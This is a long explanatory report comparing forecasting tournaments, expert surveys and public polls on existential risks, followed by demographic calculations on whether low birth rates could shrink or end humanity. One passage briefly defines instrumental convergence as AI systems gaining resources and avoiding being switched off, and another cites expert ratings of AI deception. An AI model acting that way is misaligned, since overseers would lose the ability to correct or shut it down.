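In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another, much smaller exercise with 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%. Their estimates were closer for the chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group.

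Much of the disagreement may therefore be about speed. But the thousand-year question was also broader, because it counted a large fall in population or very low reported well-being as well as extinction. A sceptic could think there is a good chance of widespread misery without expecting humanity to lose control of the future.

### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 short-run questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts had both badly underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than expected on three standard tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. In July 2025 AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for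 school pupils. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across the four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in clean technology, experts more so than superforecasters. Experts had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000.

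Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both comfortably beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that assumed current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer medians to any one person's ranking.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run fears to trust, but it found no relation between the two. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate quarter. This weakens both the usual argument for preferring the superforecasters' low figures, that they have the better record, and the reply that the experts must be closer to the truth about extinction because they were less wrong about AI progress.

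Superforecasters would have been somewhat more worried if they had foreseen the progress in AI. After the tournament, the institute asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among the 78 who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among AI specialists who answered the same questions, it rose from 2% to 6%. Even when superforecasters assumed AGI, their estimate was lower than the one specialists gave without that assumption. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about what very capable AI would do, which benchmark scores can't settle.

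Alexander tried another way to update the estimates. The forecast for an AI catastrophe on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, had risen from 6% to 15% in the year after the tournament began. He applied the same proportional rise to the superforecasters' estimate and got about 5% for AI. A similar calculation gave 11% for a catastrophe from any cause. That would put AI slightly above the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear war, though nuclear forecasts might have moved as well. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

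Forecasts also depend heavily on who makes them. In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, over three times the superforecasters' figure on a very similar question. Alexander guessed that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk. He had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33%, and in response to the tournament he lowered it only to between 20% and 25%.

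### The panels of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers over three years, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts in the first three rounds were for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies expected, who were saying that superintelligence was imminent. About half of the variation in the experts' answers came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

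These experts may be repeating the mistake of 2022. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from a later round, the Forecasting Research Institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The panel has also had trouble with its questions. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report on one question after readers objected. The question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would answer, but the first version of the report treated these predictions as the panellists' own probabilities. Reciprocal scoring depends on keeping the two separate.

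By June 2026 superforecasters no longer seemed to expect AGI later than experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, both assuming it arrives this century. To count as AGI, AI had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is mainly not physical. In 2022 superforecasters had given AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2030, and experts 9%. The questions and participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but disagreement over dates seems to explain less of the gap than it once might have.

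Later in 2026 the panel forecast catastrophes again, in a round reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panel members were asked how likely it is that more than 10% of the world's people will die in a catastrophe from any source, and in one that AI directly causes. Other questions were about smaller disasters, the cost of cybercrime, and whether any of the ten largest economies will become less democratic. The question about democracy is closer to the fear of permanent tyranny than anything in the 2022 comparison of causes. But catastrophe is still defined by the number of deaths, so a population shrinking because of low birth rates would not count.

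Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a separate study, covered a shorter period and used a lower threshold of at least ten million deaths from nuclear war. Experts in the study put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2045 at 5% and considered conflict between Russia and NATO the most likely source. Superforecasters again gave a much lower figure.

### What AI researchers say about extinction

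Surveys of this kind go back to at least July 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University polled people at a conference there on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19% overall, 5% from superintelligent AI and 1% from nuclear war. Both Hadshar and the institute still quote the AI and nuclear figures for comparison. The poll was informal, and its respondents were already interested enough in the subject to attend the conference. They rated weapons built by molecular nanotechnology, which would assemble materials atom by atom, as high as AI. The tournament's comparison of causes, fourteen years later, had no separate line for nanotechnology, so at least one of these rankings reflects what worried specialists at the time.

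*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, reports a survey of AI researchers, who are a different group from people who study catastrophe. Grace's team invited people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied in the autumn of 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad (for example, human extinction). A 2022 round, with 738 replies, produced the same median.

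Individual estimates varied widely around the average. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Yet about two-thirds thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Many researchers evidently expect AI to turn out well but still see a real chance that it ends in disaster.

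The 5% is not directly comparable with the 3% that AI specialists gave in the tournament, because an "extremely bad" outcome need not involve any deaths and the question set no deadline. The survey also covered only AI, so it cannot be used to rank AI against other threats. Its main value is that it included far more people than the few dozen specialists in the tournament, and that their profession has commercial and personal reasons to think well of its own work. The low response rate makes the result less certain, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about its future.

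Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). They fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to systems with very different goals. The least worried experts tended to know least about such ideas.

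Field concluded that explaining the basic concepts would be a good place to start. That may be right, but worry could also be what leads people to read about the subject, since a researcher who finds it far-fetched has little reason to learn its vocabulary. Most of the experts (78%) did agree with the more modest claim that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

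## How the public and institutions rank the threats

Opinion polls reach far more people than any panel of forecasters, but respondents usually choose from a list of options rather than give probabilities. The resulting ranking depends partly on which options the pollster lists and whether the question is about harm to a country or human extinction.

### Threats to one's own country

The widest recent comparison is Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats*. In early 2025, Pew, an American polling organisation, asked 28,333 adults in 24 countries and another 3,605 in the United States about five threats. In the median country, 72% of adults called false information online a major threat, 70% the state of the global economy, 69% terrorism, 67% climate change and 60% infectious disease.

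In Pew's poll on five threats, terrorism ranked first in India, Israel, Nigeria and Turkey. Climate change did not rank first in any country, although concern about it was higher overall than in 2013. Pew did not ask about AI, nuclear war or population decline, so the poll doesn't show how people would have ranked them.

Pew Research Center (2025) asked respondents whether each item was a major threat, a minor threat or no threat to their own country. Nigerians can reasonably call terrorism a major threat on that question without believing that it could end civilisation. Answers also follow recent events. About 18 months after the Hamas attack of October 2023, 96% of Jewish Israelis and 61% of Arab Israelis called terrorism a major threat. In nine advanced economies, the share calling infectious disease a major threat fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025, as the Covid pandemic receded.

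Pew also changes its list between surveys. *The World Is Increasingly Wary of the U.S., Says Pew Survey* (Dobush, 2019) describes an earlier round in which the choices included the militant group ISIS, cyberattacks from other countries and North Korea's nuclear programme, and climate change was a bigger worry than terrorism. People rate each item separately, so a new item can push an old one down the order without lowering its score. Climate change has since fallen in rank, partly because people are less concerned about it, as Pew also found, and perhaps partly because the other items on the list have changed.

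### What people think could end humanity

For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the polling company YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three causes they thought most likely to lead to human extinction. The table gives the seven most popular answers, with the split by party.

| Cause of extinction | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 56% | 55% |
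| Climate change | 34% | 56% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 14% | 17% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 5% | 19% |

These figures are shares of people, not probabilities. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible can still tick three causes, and many people do think it remote. In a 2022 YouGov poll, 47% of Britons thought humans would last at least another thousand years or never die out. The American poll had a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points, so the gap between AI and volcanoes is too small to show a real difference.

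Nuclear war's lead is much more secure. It hardly varies by party, and it appears elsewhere too. In several Western countries, YouGov found that 53% to 65% of people chose nuclear war and 9% to 16% chose AI. In February 2026, Public First polled more than 10,300 adults in five countries for Politico. Origo's *Sokkoló adatok* (2026) reported that 46% of the Americans polled thought a world war could start within five years. At least a third of people in the United States, Britain, France and Canada thought somebody might use nuclear weapons in that time.

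The share of people who chose climate change varied far more by party and age. Democrats chose it as often as nuclear war, while Republicans put it below asteroids and religious apocalypse. Nearly half of adults under 30 chose it, compared with about a quarter of those over 45.

The choices did not include terrorism, and "a religious apocalypse" is a poor substitute for religious extremism. Some of the 12% who chose it may have had a holy war in mind, but others presumably meant an act of God rather than anything believers might do. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the public ranks the threat that Musk named.

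### Grouping the causes, or leaving them open

The threat that ranks first in a poll can depend on how the pollster groups the threats. YouGov (2022) gave 1,747 British adults a list of separate causes; 43% chose nuclear war and 42% chose climate change. When YouGov asked Britons that year about broad classes of cause instead, 51% chose the environmental class, which included climate change and asteroids. Nuclear weapons were in a technological class with AI.

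Researchers can also let people write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people in Britain for the three factors most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. It estimated that 58% of adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI. The order closely matched that of an earlier YouGov poll that had used a list.

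People who are shown no list of threats still put climate change, nuclear war and pandemics well ahead of AI, which is good evidence that the list does not create the public's main fears. However, people may not mention a danger they rarely hear about, even if they would take it seriously once somebody raised it.

### Why AI can worry most people and still come fifth

People sound much more alarmed when asked about AI by itself. YouGov found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, 29% of them very concerned. A poll covered in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) found a similar level of worry in the United States.

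Public First, again polling for Politico, asked about 2,100 American adults on 13–15 September 2026 how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, 17% thought this almost certain, 20% saw a substantial risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that this total ranged from 55% to 65% across six countries, while 22% to 33% saw very little risk or none.

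The headline figure of 63% depends on counting "moderate" as agreement. Someone who puts the risk at 5% might well call it moderate, as might someone who puts it at 40%. The timing also mattered, because the interviews took place just after Amodei's call to slow AI development, when warnings from AI companies were prominent in the news.

This is consistent with AI's low place in the lists. Someone who sees a moderate risk from AI can still think that nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely, and YouGov lets respondents choose only three threats. People who say they are "concerned" may also mean that an outcome would be terrible, not that they expect it.

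In 2023 polling, YouGov found that Americans were more likely to say they were concerned about human extinction when the question named a possible cause. This is illogical, because extinction by one particular route cannot be likelier than extinction by any route. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Answers about AI and technology in general show a similar pattern. YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned that AI would do so. AI is a technology, so concern about technology should be at least as high as concern about AI. However, the polls took place at different times, and one grouped people by party while the other grouped them by ideology, so wording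 may explain only part of the gap.

Comparing answers to the same question over time avoids this problem. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. Concern has since risen by 19 points among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. In Britain, only 5% chose AI from YouGov's list of causes in 2016, and YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) described a sudden jump after chatbots such as ChatGPT became popular. Because wording cannot explain either rise, both reflect real changes in opinion. News coverage probably explains them, however, so they are not independent evidence about the danger.

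People may also believe a danger is real and still give it low priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important political issues. The title overstates the result, because a voter with two choices may pick the cost of living and health care and still care about AI. But many of the 27% probably don't mean "likely" as literally as they would if they were talking about a house fire, since otherwise more of them would have chosen AI.

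### The threat that pollsters leave out

YouGov's 2025 American list named eleven causes, including a zombie apocalypse (chosen by 3%) and an alien invasion (2%), but not low birth rates. Those who feared depopulation had to pick "other", which got 5% in total, and people tend to overlook that option when a long list offers plausible answers.

YouGov came closer in 2023, when it asked Americans how concerned they were about various possible causes of extinction, including "inability to have children". But a worldwide inability to have children suggests a disease or poison that makes people infertile, whereas fertility has mostly fallen because people have fewer children than they could.

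Rethink Priorities let people write any answer, which gave them a fairer chance to mention low birth rates, but birth rates are not among the leading answers it reports. However, its question covered only the next hundred years, so, as with the forecasting tournament, someone who believed low fertility would end humanity in a thousand years had no reason to mention it. The polls therefore suggest that few people think of depopulation as a way for humanity to die out soon. They don't show how people would rank it over a longer period, or how many see it as a threat to their own country, which is closer to what Musk usually talks about.

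### Percentages make small risks look large

Even when people give probabilities, the answer format affects how high their estimates are. The Forecasting Research Institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage. It asked others for the chance as odds of one in some number, and showed them the odds of familiar rare events for comparison. The second group's estimates were several orders of magnitude lower.

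People probably think of 1% as the smallest reasonable answer, although it is a very large chance of extinction. Odds make it easier to say one in a million. But the reference events may bias answers downward, because a list of tiny odds suggests that the right answer is tiny too. The experiment therefore does not establish which answer reflects what people really think, and many may have no settled number. A lay estimate of a few percent is not directly comparable with the tournament's medians. People's ranking of several threats should change less with the format than their numbers do, provided that the format shifts all the estimates by a similar amount.

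Surveys that offer ready-made ranges can also inflate very low estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard University that had come to hear Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They offered seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity. The lowest was "under 5%", and they counted every answer in it as 2.5%, so they would have recorded James Fodor's estimate of 0.05% as fifty times its actual value.

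Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. AI researchers who answered a similar question in their own words in 2023 gave a median of 5%. Most of that gap must come from who chose to attend, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. They also told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Such an assumption can make a large difference, since Ord halved his estimate of total risk when he assumed the opposite.

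After about an hour of talk and discussion, nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. Public estimates of AI risk are evidently easy to change, at least at an event where one of the speakers has written a book on the subject. The researchers' own figures differ greatly depending on whether the mean or the median is used. Their mean was 16.2%, more than three times their median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

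### Severity scores from Davos and elsewhere

Institutions tend to rank threats by severity. The best-known example is the *Global Risks Report 2026* from the World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. More than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organisations scored the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten.

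For the next two years, they ranked "geoeconomic confrontation" first, meaning states' use of sanctions, tariffs and similar measures as weapons against each other. For the next ten years, environmental risks took the top three places: extreme weather, biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse, and critical change to the Earth's natural systems. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th for the two-year period and fifth for the ten-year period. Neither ageing nor a shortage of workers made the top ten for either period.

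The forum counts something as a global risk if it would harm a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, which a severe recession could do. Ten years is also too short for low birth rates to do much harm, or for some of the worst effects of warming to appear. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the environment threatens humanity more than AI does.

A score for likely severity also gives little weight to the rare outcomes that matter most for survival. Suppose one danger is certain to cause moderate harm, which scores 4. Another has a 5% chance of ending humanity, which scores 7, and otherwise does no harm, which scores 1. The second danger's average score is 0.05 × 7 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.3, so it ranks far below the first, even though only the second could end humanity.

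In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over a five-year horizon. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Two risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a race between developers or states a 16.6% chance. The margins of error overlap, but risks with equal average severity need not have equal chances of the worst outcome.

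"Catastrophe" there meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, while the forecasting tournament required the deaths of one in ten. Using the lower threshold, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The definition also put the global collapse of democracy and authoritarian lock-in at the same level as a million deaths, though Saeri and colleagues doubt that these are equivalent. A permanent lock-in would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, while a million deaths would not.

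Medical researchers used a standard closer to Ord's in a study in *The Lancet*. They named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as threats of extinction this century, but judged both unlikely, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026). Malicious use, in which people turn AI against other people, is a different danger from misalignment.

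### Which disagreements are real

Much of the apparent conflict between the Pew, World Economic Forum and YouGov results arises because the surveys asked about different harms over different periods. The same person could consistently call terrorism a major threat to her country, expect extreme weather to do the most damage over the next ten years, choose nuclear war as the most likely cause of extinction, and see a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity.

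The disagreement between the public and specialists about extinction is harder to explain away. The public ranks nuclear war and climate change above AI, whether or not the poll lists the threats. Ord and the AI specialists in the tournament rank AI first, and Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from climate change. Some of this difference may arise because specialists are thinking about where effort would help. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, notes in *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* that its own list favours neglected problems. But the group also thinks climate change is very unlikely to cause extinction and says that some public concerns are mistaken. Rewording a poll would not remove that difference in belief.

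The public's view of nuclear war has more support among forecasters. Superforecasters also thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, though not more likely to kill everyone. People who choose "nuclear war" as a cause of extinction may be picturing the less deadly outcome.

There is not yet a public ranking of low birth rates to compare with Musk's. To get one, pollsters could list "people choosing to have too few children" alongside nuclear war and AI, and ask half the sample about the next hundred years and the other half about the next thousand.

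## How low birth rates shrink a population and whether they would stay low

Demographers track births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. World fertility was about 5 in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). It is now 2.2, close to the replacement level of about 2.1, according to the United Nations Population Fund's 2026 report, covered in *UN agency* (2026). If fertility stayed below replacement for long enough, humanity would die out even without a disaster. It is easy to calculate how long that would take, but much harder to predict whether fertility would stay low for that long.

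### Why the dividing line is just above two

Only women bear children, so a generation replaces itself when each woman has, on average, one daughter who grows up to have children of her own. Women give birth to about 105 boys for every 100 girls. As the economists Geruso and Spears explain in *With a Whimper*, 100 women therefore need 205 births to have 100 daughters, plus one or two more because a few children die young. In general:

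replacement level = 2.05 ÷ share of girls who survive to have children

If 99% of girls survive, replacement level is 2.07 children per woman. The usual figure of 2.1 allows for slightly more deaths. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) puts the level for the whole world nearer 2.20, because more children die in poor countries (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). That implies that about 93% of girls survive. If half of them died, women would need more than four children each to keep the population steady.

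The size of each generation then follows from the size of the last:

next generation = this generation × (fertility ÷ replacement level)

American fertility in 2020 was 1.66 children per woman. If replacement level is 2.075, each generation at the American rate is 1.66 ÷ 2.075 = 0.8 times the size of the one before. A population of 10 billion would fall to 8 billion after one 30-year generation and 6.4 billion after two, halving in about 93 years. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of fertility. The last column uses the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction, 5,000 people.

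| Children per woman | Each generation relative to the last | Years to halve | Years to 1 billion | Years to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 96% | 565 | 1,880 | 11,800 |
| 1.8 | 87% | 146 | 490 | 3,060 |
| 1.66 | 80% | 93 | 310 | 1,950 |
| 1.2 | 58% | 38 | 130 | 790 |
| 0.75 | 36% | 20 | 70 | 430 |

The world's population would have to halve about 21 times to fall from 10 billion to 5,000, so extinction is remote even at birth rates that would shrink a country alarmingly within one lifetime. The rate in the bottom row is slightly below South Korea's present rate of around 0.8. For the world to follow that row, every society would have to match South Korea's rate and stay there for 14 generations.

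Small differences in the birth rate matter most near replacement level. Going from 1.8 children per woman to 2.0 makes the decline almost four times slower. A birth rate below replacement can therefore mean anything from a gentle decline over millennia to a collapse within a few generations.

### Why the population is still growing

World population keeps rising even though fertility is close to replacement, because past growth left many young people. They are now having children, while the much smaller generations born before them are dying. Demographers call this population momentum. UN DESA's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the United Nations' official projections, attributes 79% of the growth up to 2054, or about 1.4 billion people, to this momentum. The number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion in 2024 to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, so the number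 of births can stay steady for a while even as families get smaller.

Momentum can also prolong a population's decline. After several decades of low fertility there are few young women and many old people, so deaths outnumber births for years even if every woman goes back to having two children. If a society responds only once its population is visibly shrinking, the decline will therefore continue for decades.

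### Two dates for the peak

In the UN's central projection, world population rises from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. These figures date from July 2024 and are still the latest. UN budget cuts have delayed the next revision from 2026 to 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056, nearly 30 years sooner. They think humanity is probably already below replacement. Estimates of when this happens differ partly because they use different definitions of replacement. On the UN's figures, fertility falls below 2.1 around 2050, but it falls below replacement earlier if the global replacement level is set higher than 2.1. [Re]Group, which defines replacement by surviving children, gives a date of 2036.

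Aris reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick compared the UN's projections with registered births in 37 countries and found about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. La Nación's *La carambola a tres bandas de la economía del cambio demográfico* adds that 33 of the 37 had fewer births in 2024 than the UN had forecast. Errors so consistently in one direction are good evidence that the projections for those countries are too high. But the comparison covers only countries with nearly complete birth registration, according to Chip.pl's *Czy ludzkość przestała się rozmnażać?* (2026). That probably excludes many of the high-fertility countries where most future population growth is expected, so the global shortfall could be smaller.

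The UN's low-birth scenario also has an early peak. In that scenario, cited in *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. China recorded 5.6 births per 1,000 people in 2025, which is between the UN's central projection of 6.2 and its low projection of 4.7.

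The UN has projected population well over periods of a few decades. Its 1990 projection for 2025 was off by only 3.6%, as Geruso and Spears point out, and its 1968 projection for 2000 by 4.6%. Momentum explains much of this accuracy, because most of the adults of the next 30 years are already alive. It helps much less in projecting the 22nd century, because the parents of children born then have yet to be born themselves. The UN has also revised its outlook for this century, raising the chance that population will peak before 2100 from roughly 30% about a decade ago to 80% now.

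On balance, the evidence suggests that world population will peak earlier and lower than the UN's central projection, though perhaps not as early as 2056. The date matters less for the survival of civilisation than for pensions or energy demand. Even in the low scenario, about as many people would be alive in 2100 as in 2011, and the population after that would depend on how long fertility stays low.

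### Four-fifths of all births

Few demographers project populations beyond 2100. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) does so by using the UN's central projection for every country until 2100, then moving each country's fertility gradually towards a chosen long-run level. It assumes life expectancy rises to 100, so its results do not depend on pessimism about health.

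In the *With a Whimper* version of these projections, if world fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, annual births fall below 20 million by 2345, from a peak of about 146 million in 2012. Annual births were last below 20 million in the ninth century. After 2345, births take another hundred years to halve, close to the 93 years in the simple calculation above. If fertility settles at 1.2, the present level in East Asia, world population drops below 1 billion in 2340 and halves again in 40 years.

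Geruso and Spears also added up all the births still to come. If fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, there would be fewer than 30 billion, compared with about 120 billion since the species began, so four-fifths of everyone who will ever live would already have been born. The total is finite because each generation is smaller than the last by a constant proportion. If each is 0.8 times the size of the one before, all generations together are only five times the size of the first. The long-run fertility rate makes little difference to the share of births still to come, which is about 23% if fertility settles at 1.8 and 14% if it settles at 1.0.

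They compare this with a drawing by Will MacAskill that shows the possible human future as rows of stick figures, each standing for 10 billion lives. He assumes 10 billion people alive at a time for 500 million years, which would take five million figures. With fertility at 1.66 children per woman, there would be three figures, or about 30 billion lives.

That comparison is striking but slightly unfair, because MacAskill was describing what humanity could achieve, whereas Geruso and Spears extend one assumption indefinitely. They admit that there is "something silly" about projecting the decline down to the last couple. They mainly worry that a few centuries of low fertility could leave humanity small enough for some other disaster to wipe it out. Their argument therefore treats depopulation mainly as a risk factor, and it does not require low fertility to last for 2,000 years.

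*The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) gives more weight to the possibility that low birth rates could literally cause extinction. It fits a regression curve to past fertility, extends it to a long-run level of about 1.35 children per woman, and projects a population of roughly 10,000 around the year 3000. The arithmetic is sound, but a curve fitted to a few decades of data is very weak evidence about the next thousand years. The paper argues that 1.35 is realistic because most of the world is already below replacement, but this doesn't show that fertility would stay that low for centuries. It also gives South Korea's current fertility as 0.6, well below the actual rate.

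A recovery in fertility would stop the fall, but the population's eventual size would depend on when the recovery began. Spears and colleagues calculated that if fertility starts to return to replacement in 2125 and then stays there, the population settles at about 8 billion. If the return begins in 2175, it settles at between 2 and 4 billion, depending on how low fertility went first. Replacement fertility holds a population at whatever size it has reached and does not rebuild it, so a 50-year delay could reduce the long-run population by half or more.

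### The "2.7 children" study

A *PLOS One* study drew attention in 2025 because it seemed to show that replacement level was far too low. Cuaresma, Okabe and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions* that a population needs about 2.7 children per woman to reliably avoid eventual extinction. Their model follows family lines over many generations and allows for chance in the number, sex and survival of each person's children.

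Chance can end a line of mothers and daughters even when women have enough children on average to maintain the population. A woman might have two sons, or a daughter who has no children. If women have one surviving daughter each on average, every such line eventually dies out, but the population stays the same size because the lines that have not yet died out grow to replace those that have. Family names disappear in the same way in countries whose populations are not shrinking.

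In a standard model of random births, the risk of extinction falls quickly with population size. Suppose fertility is 5% above replacement and the number of surviving daughters per woman varies randomly around the average (a Poisson distribution). One woman's female line then has about a 91% chance of eventually dying out. For ten women, the chance that all their lines die out is 37%. For 1,000 women, it is negligible, about 1 in 10^43.

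Luck has a similarly small effect on average fertility in a large population. If family sizes typically differ from the mean by about one child, luck will move the average by around 0.1 in a village with 100 mothers, but by only about 0.00003 among a billion. World fertility of 2.1 or 2.2 would therefore sustain a population of billions, and 2.7 is not a new replacement level.

Okabe and colleagues expected most family lines to disappear, but they did not claim that large developed countries face imminent extinction. Their threshold applies mainly to small groups, such as speakers of a rare language or survivors of a catastrophe. It would matter for the whole species only after the population had fallen to perhaps a few hundred people. By then, low fertility would already have caused nearly all of the decline simply by making each generation smaller than the last.

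### No country has come back so far

The best measure of a recovery in birth rates is completed cohort fertility, the average number of children women have had by the end of their childbearing years. The annual fertility rate can mislead because it falls when women merely postpone having children. If the average age at which women give birth rises by a tenth of a year every year, the annual rate is about 10% too low, so women who will end up with 1.8 children each appear to be having only 1.62.

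Geruso and Spears found that in 27 countries with reliable records, average lifetime births have fallen below 1.9 for some group of women born since 1950, and the average has not gone back above two in any of them. It is now 1.8 in Canada and 1.4 in Japan. Geruso and Spears see nothing to make fertility settle at two, because a country's average results from couples each choosing the size of their own family.

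This record is impressive, but it covers only about one generation of mothers, since women born in 2000 will not have finished having children until about 2045. Suppose each country independently had a 10% chance of recovering per generation. The chance of seeing no recovery in 27 countries would be about 6%, so the record casts doubt on a chance that high but does not rule it out. Yet if the world as a whole had a 10% chance of recovering per generation, the chance of no recovery over ten generations would be only 35%. The countries also share technology and culture, so they are not 27 separate tests, and the record is even weaker evidence about the next 300 years.

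Annual fertility rates have recovered in many places, but the gains have seldom lasted. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) examined 55 countries and territories where fertility had dropped below 1.5 births per woman by 2006. In 40 of them it later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point, but in 32 of those 40 it has since fallen back below 1.5. Much of the rise happened because the trend towards later births slowed, so women were not necessarily having larger families.

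The decline has also spread far beyond rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimated fertility trends for 236 countries and territories since 1950, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Their model separates a worldwide trend from national ones. The national trends now drive the decline, and 219 of them point downwards with no sign of levelling off. In the Philippines, national surveys show a fall from 2.7 children per woman in 2017 to 1.7 in 2025, and Thailand's rate has fallen below one.

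Birth rates can fall a long way without most people changing their behaviour. In the paper's example, out of 100 women, 15 have no children, 10 have one, 60 have two, 10 have three and five have four, an average of 1.8. If 11 more women have none, 13 more have only one and nobody has four, the average drops to 1.3, although three-quarters of the women have as many children as before. Presumably a recovery could also come from a minority. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that it will, because they suspect modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They call this a conjecture, and they reached it largely because other explanations, such as housing costs and women's education, did not fit the pattern.

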